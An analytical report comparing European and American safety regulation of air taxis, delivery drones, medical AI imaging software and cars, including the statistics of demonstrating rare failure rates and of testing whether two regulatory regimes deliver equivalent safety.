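EASA's special condition for air taxis, first issued in 2019, applies the airliner standard to any that carry paying passengers or fly over cities. Under that standard, each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a failure likely to kill those on board, may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The FAA's target varies with the type of aircraft. Its guidance for small aeroplanes ranges from one such failure in a million hours for the simplest single-engine types to one in a billion for commuter aircraft. The FAA sets criteria for each air taxi design individually,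 and on the small-aeroplane scale an aircraft with four passengers would fall below the strictest class.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft's total risk depends on how many conditions it has. Suppose there are 100, each exactly at its limit, and 1,000 air taxis fly 2,000 hours a year each. With a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, the fleet would have a catastrophic failure about once every five years. With a limit of one in 100 million, it would have about two a year. Real designs should do better, because most conditions fall well inside their limits.

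No maker can prove such figures by flying. After n hours without a failure, a maker can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. Makers instead rely on analysis of components and backups, so two agencies with the same target could still disagree about whether a design meets it.

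China was the first to certify a passenger aircraft with no pilot on board. In October 2023 its aviation authority, the CAAC, granted a type certificate to EHang's EH216-S, which has two seats and 16 rotors. In March 2025 it gave two operators certificates to sell sightseeing flights in Guangzhou and Hefei. The CAAC wrote special conditions for this one model, so the type certificate shows that the aircraft met those conditions, not that it would meet EASA's limit.

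By the end of 2025, no foreign authority was known to have accepted the certificate as its own approval of the design. Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil and Spain had allowed demonstrations under trial or special permits. These permits allow an aircraft to fly only in a set place for a set purpose, and the next customer must apply for a new one.

### Adoption and accidents

Drone delivery is well past the trial stage in some places. By the companies' own counts, the American company Zipline passed one million deliveries in April 2024, Alphabet's Wing had made more than 350,000 by 2024, and China's Meituan had filled more than 450,000 orders by the end of 2024. Manna, the main operator in Ireland, had made more than 150,000 deliveries by early 2025.

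These totals are weak evidence of which regime works better, because companies report worldwide figures. Most of Zipline's early deliveries took blood and medicines to clinics in Rwanda and Ghana. Demand also differs. Dousi, who heads innovative air mobility at EASA, told a conference in September 2026 that Europeans favour medical flights but need more persuading about other deliveries (Commercial UAV News, 2026). Europe has also been slow to carry out some of its plans. Its rules for U-space, designated airspace with shared traffic services for drones, have applied since 2023, but McNabb notes that few such areas are operating.

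The accident record is even more limited. Amazon paused deliveries for about two months in early 2025 after two of its drones crashed in rain at a test site in Oregon. That October, two more hit the same crane in Arizona. Neither event caused a serious injury. Zipline says its drones have flown more than 100 million miles without a serious injury. At about 60 miles an hour, that is roughly 1.7 million flight hours. A clean record of that length is still consistent with a death rate of up to 1.8 per million hours, nearly twice SORA's target. Much of the flying was also over countryside, where a crash would rarely hit anyone.

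Accident data cannot yet show whether Europe's rules or America's are safer. Part 107 requires a report only after a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other property. Operators do not have to report their flight hours, so nobody can calculate an accident rate. Part 108 would help by requiring operators to report each drone's flight hours, as well as losses of control and malfunctions that send drones into unauthorised areas.

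### Same outcome, different rules

Officials from both agencies argued in September 2026 that the differences matter less than they seem. Robert Reckert of the FAA told the conference that "the safety outcome that we're looking for is the same". On this view, each agency can keep the method that suits it. EASA must work with 31 member states, each with at least one aviation authority, and Dousi called SORA "a good compromise". The FAA prefers to permit limited operations, collect data and write rules based on the data, an approach EASA wants to copy where it can. A single text would force one side to rebuild its system, perhaps with no gain in safety.

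The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Both agencies consider the same dangers, but SORA has a target that anyone can check against a flight log, while Part 108 would set limits on weight, fleet size and nearby crowds and leave reliability to industry standards. Nobody can tell whether the two approaches would produce the same outcomes until those standards exist or the accident data improve. The suburban example suggests that outcomes would differ on some routes.

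A maker would need two approvals even if the outcomes were identical. To show by flying that its drone meets SAIL IV, with no more than one loss of control in 10,000 hours, it would need 30,000 hours without a failure by the rule above. That is 100 days for 50 drones flying six hours a day. If the FAA accepted an industry standard that counted the same flights, the maker could use its log for both approvals. If the standard required different manoeuvres or weather, the maker would have to fly much of the programme again, and a software change could lead both regulators to reconsider the evidence.

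Under the proposed American rule, a maker could declare compliance only if it built the drone in the United States or in a country with a U.S. airworthiness agreement covering drones, a condition unrelated to how the drone performs. That would shut out DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, and CSIS reports that critics call it a backdoor ban. Reckert and Dousi pointed to their agencies' long cooperation on crewed aircraft as the model for drones. Until the agencies extend that cooperation to drones, an American maker with an accepted declaration would still need EASA to verify its design for the suburban route, and its customer would still have to apply to a national authority for permission to fly.

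## Medical AI and the question of what counts as evidence

When a delivery drone fails, it usually falls and somebody notices. When a program misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray, the error can go unnoticed, because the doctor may miss it too and the patient may not come back for weeks. Medical regulators therefore rely heavily on tests that the maker runs before sale, and the American and European systems differ over which tests are enough.

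Annalise Enterprise CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays, has gone through both the European and US systems. Its Australian maker, Annalise.ai, is now called Harrison.ai. In Europe the program detects up to 124 findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Annalise.ai software gets nod in Europe, Singapore*. In the United States the company has nine clearances covering 13 uses, including those for its brain-scan software, according to its *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*.

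### The American route

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI programs fall into class II and reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, known as the predicate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists intended use, technology and performance testing as the points of comparison. A 510(k) clearance therefore means that the new product is about as safe and effective as an older one, which the FDA may have cleared the same way.

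A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a De Novo classification, which creates a category that later makers can cite. In February 2018 the FDA used this route for ContaCT, a program that checks brain scans for signs of stroke and alerts a specialist. The resulting category, triage software, now includes chest X-ray programs. Two months later the agency granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites.

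High-risk (class III) devices need premarket approval. The maker must supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, regardless of what other devices are on the market.

Few AI products go through premarket approval. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614 entries by September 2026 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614.

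The FDA cleared one version of the Annalise chest X-ray program in March 2023, according to the record reproduced in Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Trauma*. The clearance covers triage for two findings, fluid around the lungs and free air in the abdomen. The program moves suspicious X-rays up the queue, and a clinician still reads them all. The FDA's review of a later Annalise triage product took 95 days, from 28 November 2025 to 3 March 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

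The main evidence for triage software is a test on stored images that experts have already labelled. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports a test of BriefCase, a program that flags collapsed lungs. Its maker ran it on 619 X-rays, 139 of which showed the condition. It flagged 94.2 per cent of those and correctly left 90.8 per cent of the rest unflagged.

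The program's flags would be wrong more often in a hospital where collapsed lungs are rarer than in the test set. More than a fifth of the test X-rays showed a collapsed lung, so about three flags in four were right. If only one X-ray in 100 showed one, then out of 10,000 X-rays the program would catch 94 of the 100 collapsed lungs and also flag about 910 X-rays without one, roughly ten false alarms for each real case. That may be acceptable in a program that sorts a queue, where a false alarm only wastes some time, but it would be much less acceptable in one that made the diagnosis.

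### The dispute over reader studies

For software that marks or diagnoses a finding, the FDA often also expects a reader study, in which radiologists read the same cases with and without the program and the maker compares their accuracy. These studies are expensive, and a program that covers 124 findings would need evidence on each one. Harrison.ai says this burden is why its American and European products differ.

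In October 2025 the company asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review. Makers that already held a clearance could have added new capabilities without another submission if they met conditions such as monitoring their products after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most public comments also opposed the exemption. The FDA's main reason for refusing was that one clearance doesn't show that a maker will test its next product properly. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared for one category of detection or diagnosis software, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of the makers involved had received a clearance before.

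Harrison.ai takes the same figure as a sign that the standard does not fit how the technology works. The figure is compatible with both interpretations. Data on how often a hold led a maker to fix the software or drop a finding would help distinguish them, but the company says the FDA does not systematically track when makers narrow their products during review.

The two sides also disagree about how much protection the radiologist provides. Harrison.ai wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, since doctors check its suggestions anyway. The FDA replied that doctors often cannot tell at the time whether the program is right. In breast screening, for example, they may need a biopsy to find out. I think the FDA has the better argument, though that depends on how doctors behave. If they come to trust the program and look less carefully, a test of the software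 alone will miss the effect, while a reader study might catch it.

### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Under the directive it replaced, makers of much diagnostic software could self-certify. Software that informs a diagnosis now falls into class IIa or higher. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The Royal College of Radiologists' product listing for *Annalise Enterprise CXR* puts the program in class IIb in Europe and class II in the United States.

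In the EU, the maker of a device in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, a private certifier that a national government designates and supervises. About 50 notified bodies certify medical devices, and the maker chooses one and pays it. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines technical files, and the maker can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. For class IIb software, the notified body must examine the file of at least one representative device in each group of similar devices, so it may not study every program in full. The FDA, by contrast, reviews every 510(k) submission.

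The maker must also write a clinical evaluation. For software, it must show that the output relates to a real medical condition, that the program computes the output correctly, and that the results are valid for the intended patients. The regulation does not require a new trial for a class IIb program, so the maker can use published studies, tests on stored images or, under strict conditions, data from an equivalent device.

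Europe thus requires evidence about a product's clinical value, while a 510(k) requires a comparison with an existing device. However, Europe gives the maker more freedom over the form of the evidence. The intended use can also be broad. The Royal College's listing describes the Annalise program as identifying suspected findings on the chest X-rays of patients aged 16 and over, so one certificate could cover many findings.

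The European system requires more of makers after sale. Notified bodies audit makers every year, and certificates last at most five years. The maker of a class IIb device must keep collecting clinical data and update a safety report annually. Many older products have not yet faced these tests, because the EU lets devices with certificates or declarations under the old directive stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers meet certain conditions, such as not changing the design significantly.

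### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act treats medical software as high-risk if the device rules already require a notified body to assess it. Makers of such software will have to meet further requirements on training data, automatic record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These requirements were due to apply in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since publication.

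The 2026 law also offers medical devices some relief. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because the device rules already give equal or better protection. Makers can include the Act's quality requirements in their existing systems, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they can keep using the conformity assessment routes in the device rules.

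Machinery makers got more relief than medical device makers. The July law took machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach and requires the Commission to write AI requirements into the machinery rules instead. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes the mechanism for medical devices as more limited. The Commission had proposed treating medical devices similarly to machinery in December 2025, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported, but the law left them under the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mostly gave itself more time. That is a fair description for medical devices until the Commission publishes its list of exemptions.

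Notified bodies for medical devices may assess AI systems under the Act, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so a notified body that wants this work will need a separate designation by then.

### One software update under both systems

Suppose Harrison.ai retrains its chest X-ray program on images from a new brand of scanner. The program still checks for the same findings, but its results change for some patients.

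In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k). At the pace of the Annalise clearance of March 2026, that would take about three months. A maker can instead use a predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022 and the FDA explained in guidance in August 2025. In its original submission, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without another submission. The March 2026 clearance did not include such a plan.

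In the EU, the maker first decides whether a change is substantial. If it is, the notified body must review it before release. The device rules have no close counterpart to the American plan, but the AI Act will. Under the Act, when a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment will not count as substantial modifications.

| Change to the program | United States | European Union |
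|---|---|---|
| Security patch, same results | Maker documents it | Maker documents it |
| Retraining for a new scanner | New 510(k), unless an approved plan covers it | Notified body reviews it if substantial |
| One more finding | New 510(k), normally with tests for that finding | Notified body reviews it; the clinical evaluation must cover the finding |
| Reports on normal X-rays with no radiologist | Probably De Novo or premarket approval | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

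The AI Act gives makers an incentive to delay updates around 2028 and so avoid a new assessment. A program already on sale when the Act's duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them as long as its design does not change significantly. The old directive's transition period creates the same incentive.

An American change control plan depends on the quality of the test it specifies. BriefCase's sensitivity of 94.2 per cent was measured on 139 positive X-rays, with a confidence interval from 89.9 to 97.8 per cent. A test of that size would probably not reveal that a retrained version caught two per cent fewer collapsed lungs. Measuring sensitivity to within one percentage point would take about 2,100 positive X-rays. The plan saves the maker a review, but the FDA has to get the size of the test right years in advance.

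### How much evidence the products have

Few AI devices on the American market have strong clinical evidence behind them. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and medical journals for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

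Other counts, based on the FDA's own summaries, are more favourable. Windecker and colleagues (JAMA Network Open, 2025) examined 903 devices and found that 56 per cent of the summaries reported a clinical performance study. Most of the studies with a stated design were retrospective, and only 41 were prospective and 12 randomised.

The EU publishes no official list of AI devices. The best public count comes from a Dutch research group that runs a register of CE-marked radiology products. It found 100 products in 2020 and 173 in 2023. Antonissen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share with any peer-reviewed evidence rose from 36 to 66 per cent. The share with evidence beyond accuracy, such as an effect on doctors' decisions or patients' health, rose from 18 to 31 per cent. Fewer than half of the peer-reviewed papers were independent of the vendor.

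The figures for published evidence, 66 per cent for European products and 0.9 per cent for American ones, are not directly comparable. Many of the same companies sell in both markets, but the searches differed. Lunde looked for publications linked to FDA-listed devices across all of medicine, while the Dutch group collected every paper it could find on each radiology product, including small studies of accuracy. The totals also count different things. The FDA's list includes scanners with built-in AI, and a product can appear again when it receives a new clearance, so Harrison.ai's nine clearances can fill nine lines.

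Some of the best evidence on medical AI came after certification. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary mammogram reading or to reading with Transpara, an AI program already on sale in Europe and the United States. Cancers that screening missed and that surfaced before the next round came to 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. The program cut radiologists' readings by 44 per cent. Neither the FDA nor a notified body had required such a trial before Transpara went on sale.

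### Whether Europe is stricter

Europe's formal requirements for a typical X-ray program are more extensive than those of the United States. They include a clinical evaluation, regular audits, continuing collection of clinical data and a new certificate at least every five years, and the AI Act will add more duties from 2028. In the United States, a 510(k) clearance does not expire. The American rules are stricter on one point, since a public agency reviews each submission, while in Europe a company paid by the maker may review only a sample.

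In practice, European hospitals can buy an Annalise program that looks for 124 findings, while the FDA has cleared the company's software only for a short list of triage uses. Europe has also gone further in letting software work without a doctor. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark in 2022 for reporting normal chest X-rays on its own. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a September 2026 certificate that lets Vara's software do the same for normal mammograms.

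Generative AI shows a similar pattern. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device built on it, according to Mesko, and in August the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate such devices. In Europe, a German clinical assistant called Prof. Valmed, which uses a large language model, received a class IIb certificate in 2025. This comparison slightly overstates American caution, because US law excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a device, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for its advice. Hospitals can use that software without FDA authorisation. Image-reading programs don't qualify for this exclusion.

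Europe can still be harder for companies. Certification under the new device rules commonly takes more than a year, and some makers now launch in the United States first. The process can be slow and costly even when the final decision is permissive, so companies and patients' advocates can disagree about Europe while both describing it accurately.

Whether either system is safer in use is a separate question, and most of the data are American. A review of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices found that 5.8 per cent were later recalled, mostly because of software problems, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, writing in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, counted 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement.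 Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, which supports asking for better evidence before sale, although the study could not show that the missing validation caused the faults.

Reports of harm are scarcer and harder to interpret. Babic and colleagues linked 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023 to the AI devices on the FDA's list, and nearly all of the reports concerned a handful of products. The other devices may have done little harm, or they may equally have done harm that nobody recognised, because a doctor who misses a tumour that the software also missed has little reason to report the software. In 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, and Congress has since told it to report on whether it needs new powers to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service.

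No comparable European figures for AI devices are public. A 2016 comparison of devices in general found more safety problems among those approved first in Europe, but it predates the current EU rules and most medical AI. European makers must estimate in their safety reports how many people use a device, which is the number needed to turn reports of harm into a rate. The safety reports go to notified bodies and regulators, and the public cannot see them.

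## Whether different rules produce different safety

Regulators who defend their own rules often argue that two different sets of rules deliver the same level of safety, as the FAA's Robert Reckert did for drones. If they are right, a country loses no protection by accepting products that meet the other country's rules. Very few studies have tested this claim against data on injuries and deaths.

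### What equivalence means and how to test it

Countries with identical rules can still differ in safety, because one may check compliance less often than another. Different rules can also produce equal safety. For example, one regulator may require a stronger roof and another a better seat belt, and cars built to either rule may protect people equally well.

A chest X-ray program can hold both an FDA clearance and a European certificate, but having both doesn't show that the two reviews would catch the same faults.

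Officials usually judge equivalence by comparing requirements one at a time. The European Commission did this for seat-belt anchorages, lights and mirrors during negotiations on an EU-US trade agreement. According to *TTIP and Vehicle Safety*, a briefing from the European road-safety organisation ETSC, only some of the standards could count as equivalent, and the Commission's papers did not examine crash protection. Such comparisons are quick, but they cannot show whether a weakness in one part of a car outweighs a strength in another.

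A test based on outcomes has to compare products under the same exposure, meaning the same mix of conditions. Suppose one car model, sold in two countries, has 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on motorways and 1.5 on rural roads. In country A, 80 per cent of its miles are on motorways and the rest on rural roads, so its overall rate is 0.7. In country B, only 20 per cent are on motorways, so the same car's rate is 1.3, nearly double.

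Both sides must also measure the same outcome. Counts of police-reported crashes, hospital admissions and recalls depend on who reports them as well as how many people get hurt.

Finally, the two sides need a margin, the largest difference they will tolerate. They should fix it before they see the data, so that neither can pick the margin that gives the answer it wants. Suppose they choose 10 per cent. A large study finds 2 per cent more injuries in B's cars than in A's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 per cent fewer to 9 per cent more. The whole interval lies inside the margin, so the cars count as equivalent. A small study also finds 2 per cent more, but its interval runs from 30 per cent fewer to 34 per cent more. Neither study found a statistically significant difference, but the small study's interval extends beyond the margin in both directions, so it cannot show whether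 the cars are equivalent.

### Medical devices approved first in Europe or in the United States

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016, in the medical journal BMJ) followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, using a search for American approvals, safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. The United States approved 77 of the devices before Europe did. Europe approved the other 232 first, including 129 that the United States later approved and 103 with no American approval.

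Of the devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27 per cent) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 (14 per cent) of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for time, type of treatment, regulatory pathway and company size, the researchers calculated a hazard ratio of 2.9. At any given time after approval, a device with no alert or recall so far was nearly three times as likely to have one if Europe had approved it first. For recalls alone the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*. With only 11 events in the US-first group, the confidence interval for the main ratio is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2.

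This is fairly strong evidence that the two groups of devices differed, but weaker evidence that the rules caused the difference. The study counted devices, not patients, and did not adjust for how many people used each one. A fault is more likely to show up in a valve used in 100,000 patients than in one used in 500. The group approved first in Europe also includes every device that never reached the American market. The FDA might have refused some of these, which would be an effect of the rules, but the makers of others may not have applied.

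Timing is another confounder. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that devices needing a new premarket approval reached the United States a median of 36.3 months after Europe, while the gap for 510(k) devices was one month. A device that launches three years earlier may be a less mature version, which would show more faults wherever it launched. Hwang and his colleagues similarly argued that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. If so, Europe's rules still matter, because they allowed the early launch.

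The researchers said the result measured the trade-off between the two systems. American patients might wait up to three years longer, while European patients had less and poorer information about the devices. Makers had published the main trial results for only 37 of the 75 devices the study classed as major innovations. Hwang told TCTMD that the FDA could move faster on devices with strong early evidence of benefit, and that the European approach lets in some devices that are riskier or don't work.

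MedTech Europe (2015), the European device makers' association, cites a competing analysis in which the Boston Consulting Group found the same number of severe recalls in Europe and the United States. But the count is not adjusted for how many devices each market used.

The number of reported problems also depends on how closely people look for them. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, describes a British study by Heneghan and colleagues in which makers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. The regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year over those years. Devices are very unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so most of the rise probably came from better reporting. When Heneghan's team asked the makers of 192 recalled devices for details, including the clinical data behind their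 approval, four provided them.

The BMJ study predates the EU's current device rules, so the gap may have changed. Repeating the comparison would be difficult because clinical data may be withheld. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes a notified body that treats such data as commercially sensitive.

### Injuries in cars built to European and American rules

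*Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) set out to test directly whether EU and US vehicles have equivalent crash risk. The researchers worked at the University of Michigan, SAFER, a Swedish vehicle safety centre, and French and British institutes. The American carmakers' association paid for the research. Its members had an interest in the result, because evidence of equivalence would support letting EU and US carmakers sell their cars in each other's markets without changes.

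The American data came from a federal sample of investigated crashes. The European data came from similar investigations in Britain, France and Germany and from a smaller collection across eight countries. From every source, the researchers included only crashes in which somebody was hurt and a vehicle was seriously damaged, and only cars from model year 2003 or later. They studied front-seat occupants aged 13 and over, and counted injuries that scored at least 3 on the six-point Abbreviated Injury Scale or were fatal.

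They then built one statistical model of injury risk for cars made to EU rules and another for cars made to US rules. Each model accounted for the severity and direction of the crash, the person's age and seat belt use. They applied both models to the same crashes to hold exposure constant. The table gives the predicted chance of serious injury or death, given a crash of this kind.

| Crashes | US-rule cars | EU-rule cars | Difference (EU minus US, percentage points) | 95% interval | Chance that the gap is within 2 points |
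|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, United States | 3.5% | 2.3% | −1.2 | −5.1 to 2.7 | 59% |
| Front and side, Europe | 6.5% | 5.2% | −1.3 | −8.4 to 5.9 | 39% |
| Rollover, United States | 7.1% | 12.8% | +5.7 | −6.4 to 17.9 | 17% |
| Rollover, Europe | 6.7% | 10.3% | +3.7 | −5.5 to 12.8 | 25% |

European cars did better in front and side crashes and American cars did better in rollovers, so which is safer overall depends on how often cars roll over. On the central estimates for American crashes, American cars are safer overall once rollovers exceed about 17 per cent of these crashes (1.2 / (1.2 + 5.7)). For European crashes, the figure is about 26 per cent.

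The researchers also looked at equipment that prevents crashes. They compared headlamps by counting pedestrian deaths just before and after the clocks changed, when the same hour of the day switches between dark and light but people's habits stay much the same. Darkness raised the risk about a third less in the United States, perhaps because American headlamps light up pedestrians better, but the uncertainty interval included no difference. The mirror comparison favoured Europe. American cars had relatively more lane-change crashes on the driver's side, where the United States requires a flat mirror and the EU allows a curved one. The European data came from only two countries, Portugal and the United Kingdom.

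The study could not establish equivalence, mainly because the intervals were so wide. All four include zero, but they also include large differences in both directions. The last column of the table comes from the journal version, *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (2018), which borrowed the idea of a margin from tests that compare generic drugs with the originals. The paper uses an arbitrary margin of 2 percentage points to illustrate the method and says negotiators should set the real figure. That margin is generous, since it would allow a car with a 5.5 per cent risk to count as equivalent to one with 3.5 per cent. Even so, the best result was a 59 per cent chance of falling inside it.

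Two other methods in the 2015 report pointed to real differences. For both kinds of crash, one rejected the hypothesis that the two injury models were the same. Under the other, a European advantage of 0.4 to 1.8 points fitted the data from American front and side crashes much better than no difference.

Neither method shows that the rules were responsible. Regulations set a minimum, and buyers in one region may choose cars that exceed it by more. Consumer crash ratings, which differ between the regions, also influence design. Americans drive more pickups and sport utility vehicles, and electronic stability control, which helps prevent rollovers, may have been more common in one fleet than the other. The European investigations covered eight of the 28 countries then in the EU, and there were too few data to study pedestrians and cyclists.

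The European advantage in front and side crashes was especially large for unbelted people, which is hard to explain by differences in regulation because American rules, unlike European ones, include crash tests with unbelted dummies. Flannagan and colleagues concluded that observational data cannot establish the cause, and asked others to repeat the work.

ETSC put the result more firmly in its briefing, stating that a typical European car on American roads is 33 per cent safer in common front and side crashes. That figure is the central estimate (a reduction of 1.2 points from a risk of 3.5), and the briefing omits both its interval and the rollover result.

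### Why rare harms take so long to measure

Regulators most want to prevent deaths, but deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. Suppose the probability of a fatal crash is r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below r, a fleet must drive n miles without a fatal crash, where n is large enough that the chance of doing so at a rate of r is only 5 per cent. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n = ln(20) / r, or about 3/r, so a lower rate takes more miles to prove. For the same reason, air-taxi makers cannot prove their failure rates by flying.

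*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the American research organisation RAND, applied this to automated vehicles. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

Fleets have since grown, and Waymo's current fleet would cover that distance in less than four months on the same assumptions. The company's total driverless mileage had nearly reached it by mid-2026. One death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The same calculation applies to medical software. To show that a fault kills fewer than one patient in 100,000, a maker needs about 300,000 patients without such a death, nearly three times as many as in Sweden's MASAI trial.

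Comparing two rates takes far longer than putting a ceiling on one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if automated cars had 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, a fleet would need about 11 billion miles for a test at 95 per cent confidence to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For a 5 per cent improvement, it would need 215 billion. They treated the human rate as known exactly. When two countries compare their automated fleets, both rates are uncertain, and each country needs roughly

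n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

miles, where a and b are the two rates per mile and the numbers in the first bracket come from the chosen confidence and the 80 per cent chance of detection. The last column below applies this formula to a 20 per cent gap.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no event to show a lower rate | Miles to detect a 20% improvement on humans | Miles in each of two countries to detect a 20% gap |
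|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion | 26 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million | 360 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million | 146 million |

If each country had a fleet the size of Waymo's, running day and night at 25 miles per hour, detecting the gap in deaths would take about 26 years. Showing that two equally safe fleets differ by no more than 20 per cent would take about 40 years. Real robotaxis stop to charge and wait for passengers, so both would take longer.

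Conditions would change over that time. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, more than the difference in this example. Automated cars also receive new software many times a year, and miles driven under one version are only partial evidence about the safety of the next. The countries would probably rewrite their rules before they could tell whether the old ones had led to different levels of safety.

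A tolerated margin can shorten the wait for evidence if the product is better than its benchmark. Suppose regulators would accept automated cars up to 10 per cent worse than human drivers, and the cars are 20 per cent better. The required driving distance then falls from 11 billion miles to about 5 billion. The margin helps a regulator decide whether to admit a product, but helps much less in comparing two regimes whose safety is nearly equal.

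### Injuries, near misses and simulation as substitutes

Researchers therefore count more frequent events. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) uses the traditional safety pyramid, with deaths at the top, followed by injury crashes, damage-only crashes and, further down, near misses. Counts from the lower levels can substitute for counts of deaths only if the proportions between levels stay the same.

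Injuries are the most reliable substitute for deaths, and the table shows that two countries could detect a 20 per cent gap in injuries with only 360 million miles each. But the ratio of injuries to deaths can change. In the American figures there are about 71 reported injuries for every death. If an automated fleet cut injuries by 80 per cent and this ratio held, deaths would also fall by 80 per cent. The fleet would kill as many people as human drivers do only if the ratio dropped to about 14 injuries per death. That is unlikely, though not impossible, so a reduction this large is good evidence that deaths have fallen too. A 20 per cent difference in injuries between two regimes is poor evidence of a difference in deaths, because a modest shift in the ratio would be enough to cancel it.

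*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's largest reduction over its first 56.7 million miles was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Its remaining crashes are therefore a different mix from those of human drivers, and may be more or less deadly on average. Similarly, in the Michigan and SAFER study, a regulator who looked only at front and side crashes would have missed the European cars' apparent weakness in rollovers.

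Near misses are much more common than crashes, and a company can record them continuously. A common measure is time to collision, the time left before two road users hit each other if neither changes course or speed. Two cars 20 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second have a time to collision of 2 seconds. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that such measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. It finds no agreement on which threshold signals danger, unless the time is very short, and notes that many events under 1.5 seconds end safely.

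Defenders of near-miss data can argue that it only needs to lead to the same conclusion as crash data would. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking as a sign of dangerous stretches of road, describes statistical association with crashes as the main way to check this. This check works for human drivers because they crash often enough, but its results may not carry over to software that brakes earlier or harder than a person would. An automated car that brakes sharply for every doubtful object would look dangerous if judged by hard braking, even if it rarely hit anything.

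Simulation can create rare situations on demand, which road tests cannot. Kalra and Paddock recommended it, along with tests of set scenarios and pilot projects, but warned that uncertainty would remain. A simulator produces only the hazards its designers thought to include, and the death rate it estimates depends on their assumptions about how other drivers behave. If manufacturers in two countries use different simulators, a difference between their results may come from the simulators rather than the cars.

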